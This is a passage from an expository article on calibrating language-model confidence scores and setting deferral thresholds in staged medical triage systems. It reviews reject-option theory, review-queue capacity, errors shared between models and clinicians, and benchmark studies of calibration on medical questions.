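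Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when the model's errors varied from sample to sample. When the model repeated the same error, the AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, at or below chance in most tests. It can fall below chance because some right answers vary a little between samples, while these errors by definition do not. Probes on the model's hidden states did better, but their AUROC was usually lower when they had been trained on a different question set. Tan and colleagues suggest that the repeated errors may come from misconceptions common in the training data. If so, a question set on which misconceptions are widespread would have more wrong answers on which every sample agrees than a set where they are rare.

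*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when a model's reasoning was switched on. The study compared Qwen3 models of two sizes, using the same weights with reasoning on and off, and the result held for both sizes on all five benchmarks. For the smaller model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the probability of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Reasoning also made the models right more often, so this is not a reason to switch it off, but agreement between a model's answers becomes weaker evidence against the errors that remain.

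An agreement score can also be too low when a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives the example of asking which over-the-counter drug to take for a headache. Of 18 correct responses, 6 named acetaminophen and 12 named ibuprofen, and that split lowers the score. A clinic that calibrated the score on examination questions, which have one right answer each, would defer many sound answers on open questions like this one.

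Calibration can also fail to hold when a model's settings change. In Althoubi's tests of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answers with higher token probabilities were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. A clinic that chose its confidence threshold with reasoning off and later turned reasoning on could end up accepting the answers most likely to be wrong.

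## How a confidence error becomes a triage error

A staged system uses a confidence score only by comparing it with a threshold, so the harm from a wrong score depends on where the threshold is. The standard way to place it is *Chow's rule*, which takes its name from the author of *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer that reaches the patient costs $C_e$, a deferral costs $C_d$, and the reviewer is always right. An answer with a chance $s$ of being right costs $(1-s)C_e$ on average if the system accepts it, and $C_d$ if the system defers it. Accepting is cheaper when

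$$s > 1 - \frac{C_d}{C_e}.$$

If an error does as much harm as 20 deferrals (an illustrative figure), the threshold for accepting an answer is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. If answers scored 0.95 are right only 70% of the time, accepting one does an expected harm of 0.30 × 20, or 6 deferrals, compared with 1 for deferring it.

Overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence when errors are much worse than reviews, as they usually are in triage. If one error is again as bad as 20 deferrals, a system wastes only one deferral by deferring an answer that was certain to be right, but accepting an answer that was certain to be wrong does 20 times as much harm as deferring it.

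Not every calibration error causes a triage error, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability lies. If answers scored 0.99 are right 96% of the time, a system with a threshold of 0.95 still makes the correct choice. Small calibration errors near the threshold can therefore cause more routing mistakes than large errors far from it.

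When errors in the probabilities do affect decisions, a single threshold may no longer be the best rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on satellite and aerial images. A clinic could do the same by requiring a higher score for "monitor at home" than for "go to the emergency department". It would need labelled cases at each urgency level to set those thresholds, and it would learn little about unfamiliar messages from labels for familiar ones.

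Chow's rule also has a version for errors that are not equally serious, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states in general form. Each combination of true and assigned level has its own loss, and the system accepts an answer if its expected loss is below the loss of a deferral. The man with the tight chest was advised to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, with a confidence score of 0.93. Suppose, for illustration, that a deferral has a loss of 1, under-triage 50 and over-triage 5. If the remaining 0.07 consists of 0.06 for an emergency and 0.01 for something less urgent, the expected loss of accepting is 0.06 × 50 + 0.01 × 5 = 3.05, and the system should defer. If those two probabilities are swapped, the expected loss is 0.8 and the system should accept, although the confidence score is still 0.93.

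Many clinics would struggle to put a number on the harm of a missed heart attack. They can instead set a maximum error rate for accepted answers, or a minimum share of answers to accept (coverage). Franc and colleagues prove that both targets lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts an answer only if its expected loss is below a cut-off. But a clinic that holds coverage steady can't control the error rate among accepted answers when the questions change.

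### A service that receives unfamiliar messages

In this example with invented numbers, a clinic receives 1,000 messages a day. The first stage accepts 600 messages and gets 5% of them wrong, so 30 errors reach patients. The other 400 go to nurses, who we assume for now make no mistakes.

Then the clinic takes over a maternity practice, and 200 of the 1,000 daily messages are now unfamiliar (out-of-distribution). The model is as confident about these as about the rest, so the first stage accepts 60% of them, or 120. Only 70% of those accepted answers are right, which leaves 36 errors. The first stage also accepts 480 familiar messages and gets 24 of them wrong, so 60 errors now reach patients, twice as many as before.

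Coverage is still 60% and the nurses still receive 400 messages, so a manager watching a workload dashboard sees nothing unusual. Selective risk has risen from 5% to 10%, but the clinic can learn this only by checking accepted answers or hearing later what happened to the patients.

A normal-looking acceptance rate is weak evidence that a model is accepting the right questions, even when the questions have not changed. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B to decide whether to solve a mathematics problem itself or pass it to a stronger system. One version kept 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, counting a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right. But only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. These figures imply that, of every 1,000 problems, it kept about 108 that it could not solve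 and passed on about 102 that it could, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in the acceptance rate.

The clinic's system might instead give low scores to all 200 unfamiliar messages and defer them to nurses. Only the 24 errors on familiar messages would then reach patients, but the nurses' queue would grow from 400 to 520. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* covers about 160,000 calls to telephone nurses, which lasted 7.6 minutes on average. At that rate, the 120 extra reviews would take about 15 hours of nursing time a day.

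If one error is as bad as 20 deferrals, deferring the unfamiliar messages is still much better than accepting them at the usual rate. The day's errors and deferrals are together as bad as 1,000 deferrals (24 × 20 + 520) if the system defers these messages, compared with 1,600 (60 × 20 + 400) if it accepts them at that rate. But this comparison counts every deferral equally, and a deferral is worse when the queue is nearly full.

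### When the review queue fills up

Queueing theory describes what happens as the nurses approach their limit. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats deferred cases as a queue with random arrivals and several reviewers. If deferrals arrive at rate $\lambda$ and $c$ reviewers can each handle $\mu$ cases in the same period, the standard formula for the average wait is

$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}}{c\mu - \lambda},$$

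where $P_{\text{wait}}$ is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy. Suppose the clinic's nurses can handle 550 messages a day. With 400 deferrals, the spare capacity in the denominator is 150. With 520 it is 30, so the average wait grows at least fivefold, and by more than that because $P_{\text{wait}}$ rises too. If 250 of the day's messages were unfamiliar instead of 200, deferrals would reach 550. The formula then gives no finite wait, and the backlog would keep growing.

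Some patients in the queue have emergencies. If the nurses read messages in order of arrival, these patients wait as long as everybody else. Sorting the queue by urgency would help, but the obvious source of urgency estimates is the first stage, which deferred these messages because its estimates for them were uncertain.

Fixed thresholds make the problem worse because they ignore how busy the reviewers are. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies the same problem on social platforms, where posts arrive unevenly and the number of reviewers varies. Its rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed exceeds the harm from delaying other posts. In Chow's rule, this means the penalty for a deferral rises with the length of the queue. If a full queue triples that penalty, the clinic's threshold falls from 0.95 to 1 − 3/20,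 or 0.85.

Lowering the confidence threshold on a busy day is sensible if the scores are reliable. But if the queue is full because many messages are unfamiliar to the model, a lower threshold lets through more of the answers with the least reliable scores. A clinic that adjusts its threshold to the workload therefore needs to know why the workload has risen.

### Missed emergencies and average error

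An error rate over all messages can hide missed emergencies, as the under-triage rate did in the Californian emergency departments. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 1,000 messages describe emergencies, and the first stage confidently assigns four of them to routine care. The clinic has missed a fifth of its emergencies, but those four errors add only 0.4 percentage points to the error rate over all messages, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

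Average calibration error hides these errors just as well. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) explains why for systems that estimate the probability of a disorder. Most patients don't have the disorder, so most estimates fall in the lowest-probability groups and dominate the expected calibration error (ECE).

Suppose a model gives 980 messages an emergency risk of almost zero and another 20 a risk of 0.95. Four of the 980 are emergencies, and so are 16 of the 20. The gap between the predicted risk and the actual emergency rate is 0.004 in the large group and 0.15 in the small one. The ECE is therefore 0.98 × 0.004 + 0.02 × 0.15, or about 0.007, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated by this measure.

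Strong and colleagues propose a reweighted version in which part of each group's weight depends on its size and part is equal for all groups:

$$\Gamma_m = (1-\gamma)\frac{|B_m|}{n} + \frac{\gamma}{M}.$$

The new measure uses $\gamma = 0.3$ and $M = 10$ groups. In the example, the weight of the small group rises from 0.02 to 0.044, so overconfident alarms count for more. But the weight of the large group, which contains the four missed emergencies, falls from 0.98 to 0.716. The new measure is useful for checking rare high-risk estimates, but a confidently missed emergency received a low risk estimate. To find such misses, someone has to start from the 20 emergencies and count how many the system sent to routine care.

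Small average errors also matter more when missed emergencies are very expensive. For a yes-or-no decision, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, give the rule that a system should answer "yes" if the probability is at least

$$\frac{C_{\text{FP}}}{C_{\text{FP}} + C_{\text{FN}}},$$

where $C_{\text{FP}}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{FN}}$ is the cost of a miss. If a missed emergency costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, again as an illustration, the system should raise the alarm at a risk of 1%. A message with an estimated risk of 0.5% and a true risk of 2% is then on the wrong side of the threshold, even though the estimate is off by only 1.5 points. GLiDE V1.2, a model built to output calibrated probabilities, had an ECE of 2.0% on a public leaderboard's hidden questions in October 2026. That is a good result, but an average gap of that size says little about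 whether risks near 1% are accurate.

### Errors that several stages share

Real reviewers make mistakes, and this changes when a system should defer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for two imperfect stages. The system should defer only if

$$P(\text{second stage right}) - P(\text{first stage right}) > \frac{C_d}{C_e}.$$

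Chow's rule defers any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, and it assumes the reviewer is always right. If an error is as bad as 20 deferrals, that threshold is 0.95. If the nurses who review deferred answers are right 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.85, because deferring answers with higher confidence than that would prevent too few errors to justify the deferrals.

Messages that are hard for the model may also be hard for the nurse who reviews them, but using a single threshold assumes that the nurse is about equally good on every message. The table gives the number of wrong answers per 1,000 messages in the illustrative clinic, now including the nurses' errors.

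| Messages and policy | Nurses always right | Nurses right on 90% of messages | Nurses right on 90% of familiar and 75% of unfamiliar messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All familiar, 60% accepted | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 200 unfamiliar, 60% accepted | 60 | 100 | 112 |
| 200 unfamiliar, all 200 deferred | 24 | 76 | 106 |
| 200 unfamiliar, all 1,000 deferred | 0 | 100 | 130 |

If the nurses are always right, deferring the unfamiliar messages prevents 36 errors. If they get only 75% of those messages right, it prevents 6 errors and adds 120 reviews. The clinic counts one error as equal to 20 deferrals, so the benefit and the added work cancel out exactly. In this case, the system correctly identifies the messages it handles badly, but the nurses handle them hardly any better.

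*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a model err on the same cases before adopting the model. In its hypothetical example, clinicians and a model judge the same 1,000 cases separately. The clinician alone is wrong in 8.0% of cases, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of all cases but in 20% of those the model gets wrong (15 of 75), so shared errors are about twice as common as they would be if the two erred independently. A hospital that estimated the value of deferring cases to the clinician from the clinician's overall accuracy would overestimate how many of the model's errors the clinician can catch.

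A second stage that sees the first stage's answer can copy errors it would not otherwise have made. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a model gave its diagnoses either before or after seeing the clinician's. In a later analysis of 58 cases, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Agreement between two stages is much weaker evidence if one has seen the other's answer.

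The two stages' errors can overlap heavily when the second stage is another language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options to choose from, models picking at random would agree a third of the time, but one pair of related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. Upgrading both stages may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

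Two tests found that different models tend to fail on the same medical cases. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 cases, nearly all with images, to seven systems, among them ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. All seven failed the same 11 cases. Given their pass rates, about six such cases would be expected if the systems failed independently. Clinicians chose cases they expected to mislead a model, so the failure rates don't show how the systems would perform on ordinary patients, but the overlap is a reason to be wary of using one vendor's model to check another's. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026), all 11 models failed to correctly diagnose the same 122 of 915 cases, so even perfect routing of cases among those models would not have solved them.

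A human reviewer probably adds more independence than a second model. A study that Amoei and colleagues cite compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. A nurse can also phone the patient to ask for information that the first stage didn't have.

Adding a model between the first stage and the nurses can therefore increase the number of errors. Suppose the illustrative clinic adds a larger model that accepts three-quarters of the messages it receives, and that the nurses make no errors. Of the 200 unfamiliar messages, the first stage accepts 120, the larger model accepts 60 and the nurses see only 20. If the larger model tends to make the same mistakes as the first and is also right on 70% of these messages, 18 more errors reach patients, for a total of 54. Without the larger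 model, the nurses would have read all 80 deferred messages, and the total would have been 36.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence is also a poor guide to when a model should defer to a second one that is good at only some kinds of case. For example, a low confidence score on a message about pregnancy is a reason to doubt the first model's answer, but it doesn't show that a model trained in cardiology would do better.

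### Accepted answers that nobody rechecks

A staged system gets the correct answer mainly for the cases it defers. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built a system from a small Llama model, a larger one and a human expert, and tested it on medical examination questions, among others. They assume that the system, which adjusts its thresholds during use, receives the correct answer whenever it defers a question to the expert, but it gets no such feedback on answers it accepts. It estimates how many accepted answers are wrong from the models' own calibrated confidence, so if a model is overconfident on a new kind of question, the estimate will be too low.

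In the illustrative clinic, the nurses correct the answers to the 80 unfamiliar messages that the first stage defers. Those corrections could alert the clinic to a problem, but they cover only answers with low scores. To recalibrate from them, the clinic would have to guess how scores relate to accuracy above the threshold, where the 36 errors are.

Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. They address it by sending some cases for review purely to obtain a label, with at most one such case in the queue at a time so that it takes little of the reviewers' capacity. The system picks these cases from types for which it has too few labels to classify reliably. A clinic could more simply have nurses check a random sample of accepted messages.

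Random checks will detect a doubled error rate long before they reliably detect missed emergencies. If the 600 accepted messages include four missed emergencies and the nurses recheck 100 messages at random, there is about a 48% chance that the sample will contain none of the four.

### Errors of routing and errors of the answer

A wrong triage level (an answer error) and a wrong decision about who should settle the case (a routing error) are separate faults with different remedies. In the illustrative clinic, all 120 decisions to accept answers to unfamiliar questions were routing errors, because each answer had a 70% chance of being right, below the 95% threshold. Of those answers, 84 were right and 36 were wrong, so the routing errors let 36 wrong triage levels reach patients.

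The 24 errors on familiar messages match the 5% error rate the clinic had accepted for such messages, so they can be explained without any fault in the confidence scores. The clinic may still decide that 5% is too high.

A more accurate model would have made fewer errors at the same threshold, but a better confidence score would also have helped, by deferring the 120 unfamiliar messages without changing any answers. The distinction matters when a clinic chooses a model, because equally accurate models can differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of clinical record audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to meet the same reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%.

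Those figures rest on an assumption that reviewers succeed on 90% of the cases they receive. Chatrath and colleagues write the reliability of the whole system as

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h,$$

where $c$ is coverage, $a$ is accuracy on accepted cases and $a_h$ is the reviewers' accuracy on deferred ones. The accepted answers of the models they tested were right less than 90% of the time at every threshold, so no threshold could have raised reliability above 90%. They also note that $a_h$ may change with the threshold, because a stricter or looser rule sends reviewers a different selection of cases. If the reviewer would have made the same mistake, better routing cannot prevent it. Preventing it takes a better reviewer or more information about the patient.

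### Whether deferring everything is safest

If nurses made no mistakes and had time to read every message, the illustrative clinic could avoid the problem by deferring all 1,000 messages to them. The loss would be 1,000, measured in deferrals. On an ordinary day the staged system's loss is 30 × 20 + 400, which is also 1,000, so it has no advantage. When 200 messages are unfamiliar and the system accepts them at the usual rate, its loss is 1,600.

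The objection is weaker if nurses make mistakes. If they are right on 90% of messages, deferring everything to them produces 100 errors a day, while the staged system produces 70 when all the messages are familiar. The staged system makes fewer errors because the model is right on 95% of the familiar messages it answers. These accuracies are invented, and if the nurses were more accurate than the model on every kind of message, deferring everything would again produce the fewest errors.

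Capacity is the harder limit. If nurses can read 550 messages a day but receive 1,000, the backlog grows by 450 a day. After five days it is 2,250 messages, or about four days' work, and a patient who reports chest pain could wait that long for a reply, which is itself a form of under-triage. Lykouris and Weng prove a version of this for content moderation. If humans review everything or the AI decides everything, the average loss grows at least in proportion to the longest time a harmful post can stay online. With their rule for balancing harm against delay, it grows only with the square root of that time.

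Telephone triage for urgent care in England already involves such a compromise. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-clinical staff assess callers first, and about half of the patients then go on to a clinician.

Deferring every message to a reviewer makes sense where volumes are low, or where reviewers have spare time and are better than the model on every kind of message. It can also make sense to defer all messages of one kind that the clinic knows is unfamiliar to the model, if reviewers are good enough at that kind to justify the extra work. A new service could defer everything for a limited period to get a nurse's judgement on every message, including those its model was most confident about.

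## Benchmark studies of confidence on medical questions

A clinic can find out how good a model's confidence scores are by deferring every message for a while, but this takes a nurse's time on each one. Testing models on examination questions with published answers takes far less work, and most of what researchers know about model confidence on medical questions comes from such tests. A common source of questions is MedMCQA, a collection of more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations.

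### Models and specialties

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 drawn from each of 20 specialties. Each model explained and answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100 when prompted again. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the specialties.

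| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model and nearly the best calibrated, but accuracy predicted calibration poorly among the other models in the table. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy and fifth in calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini were equally accurate, but GPT-5-mini's calibration error was 50% larger.

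Averaged over the six models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Accuracy was also highest for skin diseases and lowest for social and preventive medicine. That alone could explain the gap in ECE, because a model that always reports high confidence has a higher ECE where it makes more errors. The gap therefore may not mean that the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better in dermatology. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so their ranking of specialties may not hold in a clinic whose dermatology questions are harder than the examination's.

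Some of the spread is due to chance, because the number of right answers varies from sample to sample. With 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that scored every answer at 0.9 would still have an average ECE of about 0.024, and a higher one if its scores fell into several groups. The 0.041 for skin could therefore be mostly noise, but the 0.141 is too large for that.

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 870 questions from six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and on 940 questions from five fields that medical benchmarks usually neglect. Every model did better on average in four of those five fields (biomedical engineering, clinical laboratory science, clinical psychology and occupational therapy) than in the common specialties. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, got 75% to 85% right in the common specialties and 87% to 93% in these four fields.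 A subject that is rare in benchmarks isn't necessarily hard for a language model. These questions also came from public online mock tests, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Results were very different in the fifth neglected field, speech-language pathology. All ten models answered between 27% and 35% of the four-option questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Some of these models' scores differ by 30 points or more in other fields, so faulty questions or answer keys seem at least as likely to explain the low scores as gaps in the models' knowledge.

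Results also varied by question type. Testoni and Calixto sorted the questions into six types and scored confidence with semantic entropy over ten sampled answers, the best of the methods they compared. Definitions were the easiest type for most models, and questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest. The scores were also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the harder types. On such questions, the first stage of a staged system would make more errors, and the confidence score would be worse at identifying them. OpenBioLLM-70B, a Llama model further trained on biomedical text, was the most accurate model on procedure questions, at 71.5%, but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them.

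Sampling ten answers is slow, so Testoni and Calixto also tried a faster score for two models that write out their reasoning. They counted the words, tokens, questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning. A simple regression on these counts, fitted to 40% of the benchmark questions, performed nearly as well as semantic entropy on the other 60%. The regression needs labelled answers to fit, so the score has the same weakness on unfamiliar questions as any other fitted score.

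They also tested conformal prediction on three models with 70 billion parameters, aiming for answer sets that contain the right option 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% and OpenBioLLM-70B 90.1%, but Llama-3.1-70B reached only 85.5% and missed the target in every specialty and question type. Llama may have fallen short because it repeated the same errors. The method builds each set from 20 sampled answers, so if all 20 give the same wrong option, the set can't contain the right one.

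### Token probability and stated confidence

In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, token probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and that of token probability ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 for the same two models. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was nearly useless for catching errors, since 91% of its wrong answers would have passed even at the best threshold the researchers found.

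GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. Based on the published error rates, in a staged system with the best threshold on stated confidence, it would have handled about 62% of the questions itself and answered 5% of those incorrectly. With the best threshold on token probability, it would have handled about 72% itself and answered 2% of those incorrectly. Both results are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same questions they used to test it.

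Few of the newest commercial models offer token probabilities, but their stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than it used to. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report an AUROC of 0.80 for GPT-6 Sol on examination questions and 0.77 on difficult published cases. Models can still be overconfident. On non-medical questions, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did better. Its ratings of 90 or more averaged 94.5, and 94.8% of those answers were right when the evidence was easy to find.

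Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, used a different prompt, which required each model to divide 100% among a question's four options. They took 655 licensing questions in five specialties, had GPT-4 rephrase each one twice, and gave all 1,965 versions to 12 models. The average confidence was 76.1% in right answers and 74.4% in wrong ones. Llama-3-70B had the widest gap, at 5.9 percentage points, followed by GPT-4o at 5.4. Qwen2-7B was more confident when it was wrong.

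A gap of 5.4 points is small compared with the spread of GPT-4o's ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the ratings were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.60, where chance is 0.50. Deferring every answer below a confidence threshold would therefore mean deferring many correct answers for each error caught.

Omar and colleagues also found that less accurate models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time and gave an average confidence of about 76%, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and gave an average of 63%. GPT-4o was underconfident here, although it typically rated its answers above 80 in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues. The two studies used different questions and prompts. Omar and colleagues had models divide 100% among four options, which probably lowered the ratings.

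### How the prompt changes the score of a fixed answer

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* held the answers fixed to isolate the effect of how confidence is measured. Five open models with seven to nine billion parameters answered questions from four general-knowledge and science sets, and the researchers then measured the token probability of each answer with different text before it. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt the model had originally answered, which also asked for a confidence rating.

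A change that large would make any fixed threshold unusable. The AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the text before the answer also changed which answers ranked highest. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, between these two values. The score that ranked answers better clearly switched in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

The effect on ranking was much smaller when the models chose a letter from a list, as they did in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues. The AUROC comparison then changed by 0.043 on average and never reversed. The advantage that Bentegeac and colleagues found for token probability is therefore probably not due to their particular prompt, but it may not extend to a system that writes its advice as free text.

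Stated confidence also depended on wording. When the researchers supplied an answer for the model to rate, confidence was 0.114 higher for a correct answer in the data set's standard spelling than for the same answer under another accepted name, but only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. For these small models, wording could therefore affect confidence more than correctness did. This complicates a staged system in which one model checks another's advice, since two models may phrase the same advice differently.

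### Serious errors in explanations of radiology reports

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) separated serious errors from minor ones, which examination scores do not do. They took 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital and had GPT-4o write ten questions a patient might ask about each. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every question twice, once from the report alone and once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance added. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers. In a sample of 1,200, its grades matched those of a panel of radiologists in 90.5% of cases. The radiologists had seen Gemini's reasoning before they settled their grades, so the true agreement may be lower.

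The three models made 146 errors that the grader classed as clinically significant, and 129 of them (88.4%) had a confidence rating of 8 or higher. Nearly all answers were rated that high, so a high rating was little indication that an answer was correct. The study's error rates imply that about 99% of GPT-4o mini's answers and 97% of Claude's had a rating of at least 8.

Claude's serious errors were more likely than its answers overall to have low ratings. Ten of its 26 serious errors were rated below 8, compared with only 3% or 4% of all its answers. A rule that deferred answers rated below 8 would have sent between 100 and 175 of Claude's 4,000 answers to a reviewer and caught those ten errors. The same rule would have caught seven of GPT-4o mini's 113 serious errors and none of Grok's seven. All three models are now old, but the same comparison between errors and all answers applies to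 any report that a large share of errors carried high confidence.

The models were weakest at interpretation. They explained terms adequately 98.1% of the time, but only 82.3% of their answers about how certain the radiologist was of a finding were adequate. The added personal details raised the odds of an inadequate answer by 11%, which was barely statistically significant. In one case, a model that was told the patient was 87 described a rib fracture that the report did not confirm.

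### Warnings of uncertainty and missing answers

Altering a question gives a cleaner test than comparing specialties, because the subject and the rest of the wording stay the same. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, made two such changes to 500 MedMCQA questions. First they added warnings. The strongest said that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis and that the model should answer cautiously if unsure.

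The warnings had little effect. No model's accuracy moved by more than 2.4 percentage points, and under the strongest warning average confidence fell by one to four points. Tahermazandarani and colleagues regard this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but that is debatable because the questions had lost no information. A well-calibrated model would have had no reason to lower its confidence, and doing so would have made GPT-5, which was already slightly underconfident, worse calibrated.

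Even a small drop in confidence reduced high-confidence errors in overconfident models. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.86, and the share of questions it answered wrongly with confidence above 0.8 fell from 24.8% to 16.2%. Its ratings were evidently clustered so close to 0.8 that a slight decrease moved many errors below that threshold.

In the second, harsher change, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." In the table, confident errors are the share of all questions answered wrongly with a stated confidence above 0.8.

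| Model | Right, original questions | Confidence, original | Confident errors, original | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, option removed | Confident errors, option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.81 | 3.4% | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.91 | 18.0% | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 0.90 | 24.8% | 36.8% | 0.87 | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 0.91 | 22.2% | 15.6% | 0.97 | 82.8% |
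| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 0.99 | 49.8% | 23.8% | 1.00 | 76.0% |

When no listed answer was right, every model usually chose one of the remaining wrong options. GPT-5 did so more often than GPT-4o, but with much less confidence. Only about a quarter of its wrong choices had a confidence score above 0.8, compared with about 70% of GPT-4o's. A staged system with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore have been safer with GPT-5, although GPT-5's confident errors still rose more than fivefold.

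The option that replaced the correct answer is a flaw in the design. The questions still had enough information to determine that answer, but a model that worked it out had no accurate option to choose. "None of the above" would have been a fairer replacement.

MetaMedQA, one of the datasets that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used, has 1,373 exam-style questions that offer "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" alongside four ordinary answers. For 162 questions, "I don't know" is correct because the question is malformed or concerns an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol gave that answer for 8.6% of the 162, and Jev for 10.5%.

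This failure accounts for much of GPT-6 Sol's apparent overconfidence on the set. About 148 of the model's 237 errors must have been on these 162 unanswerable questions. It answered about 93% of the other 1,211 questions correctly, not far below its average stated confidence of 97.3% on the whole set. At least 91 of its 180 errors with a confidence of 0.9 or more were on the unanswerable questions.

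GPT-6 Sol is thus better calibrated on answerable questions than its overall ECE of 0.146 suggests, and much worse on unanswerable ones. Clinics will receive many unanswerable questions. A patient may write only that "it" has come back, or leave out how long the pain has lasted, and a triage system that must pick an urgency level will do so even without this information. Adding a "cannot tell" level would let the model decline to pick one, but these results suggest that even a current model would seldom use that option without further training or prompting.

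### Rare diseases and lists without the right diagnosis

Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) compared familiar and unfamiliar rheumatology questions in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*. The familiar questions were 172 items from the Spanish examination for specialist training. The unfamiliar ones were 70 case descriptions, most of them published reports of rare rheumatic diseases or of conditions that resemble them. Each case came with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, which included the correct one in 52 cases.

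The researchers tested GPT-6 Sol, which stated its probabilities in text. They also tested Jev and other systems of the same kind, including Clef, Microsoft-Decision-1 and GPT-6 Luna (through a special OpenAI interface). The table uses the English version of the examination. An answer counts as accepted if its probability is at least 0.90.

| Model | Right, examination | Accepted answers that were right, examination | Right, rare-disease cases | Accepted answers that were right, rare-disease cases |
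|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.4% | 170 of 170 | 76.9% | 23 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.7% | 127 of 127 | 63.5% | 21 of 22 |
| Clef | 93.0% | 132 of 137 | 59.6% | 5 of 5 |
| Jev | 91.9% | 130 of 132 | 50.0% | 11 of 13 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 86.0% | 132 of 138 | 40.4% | 11 of 15 |

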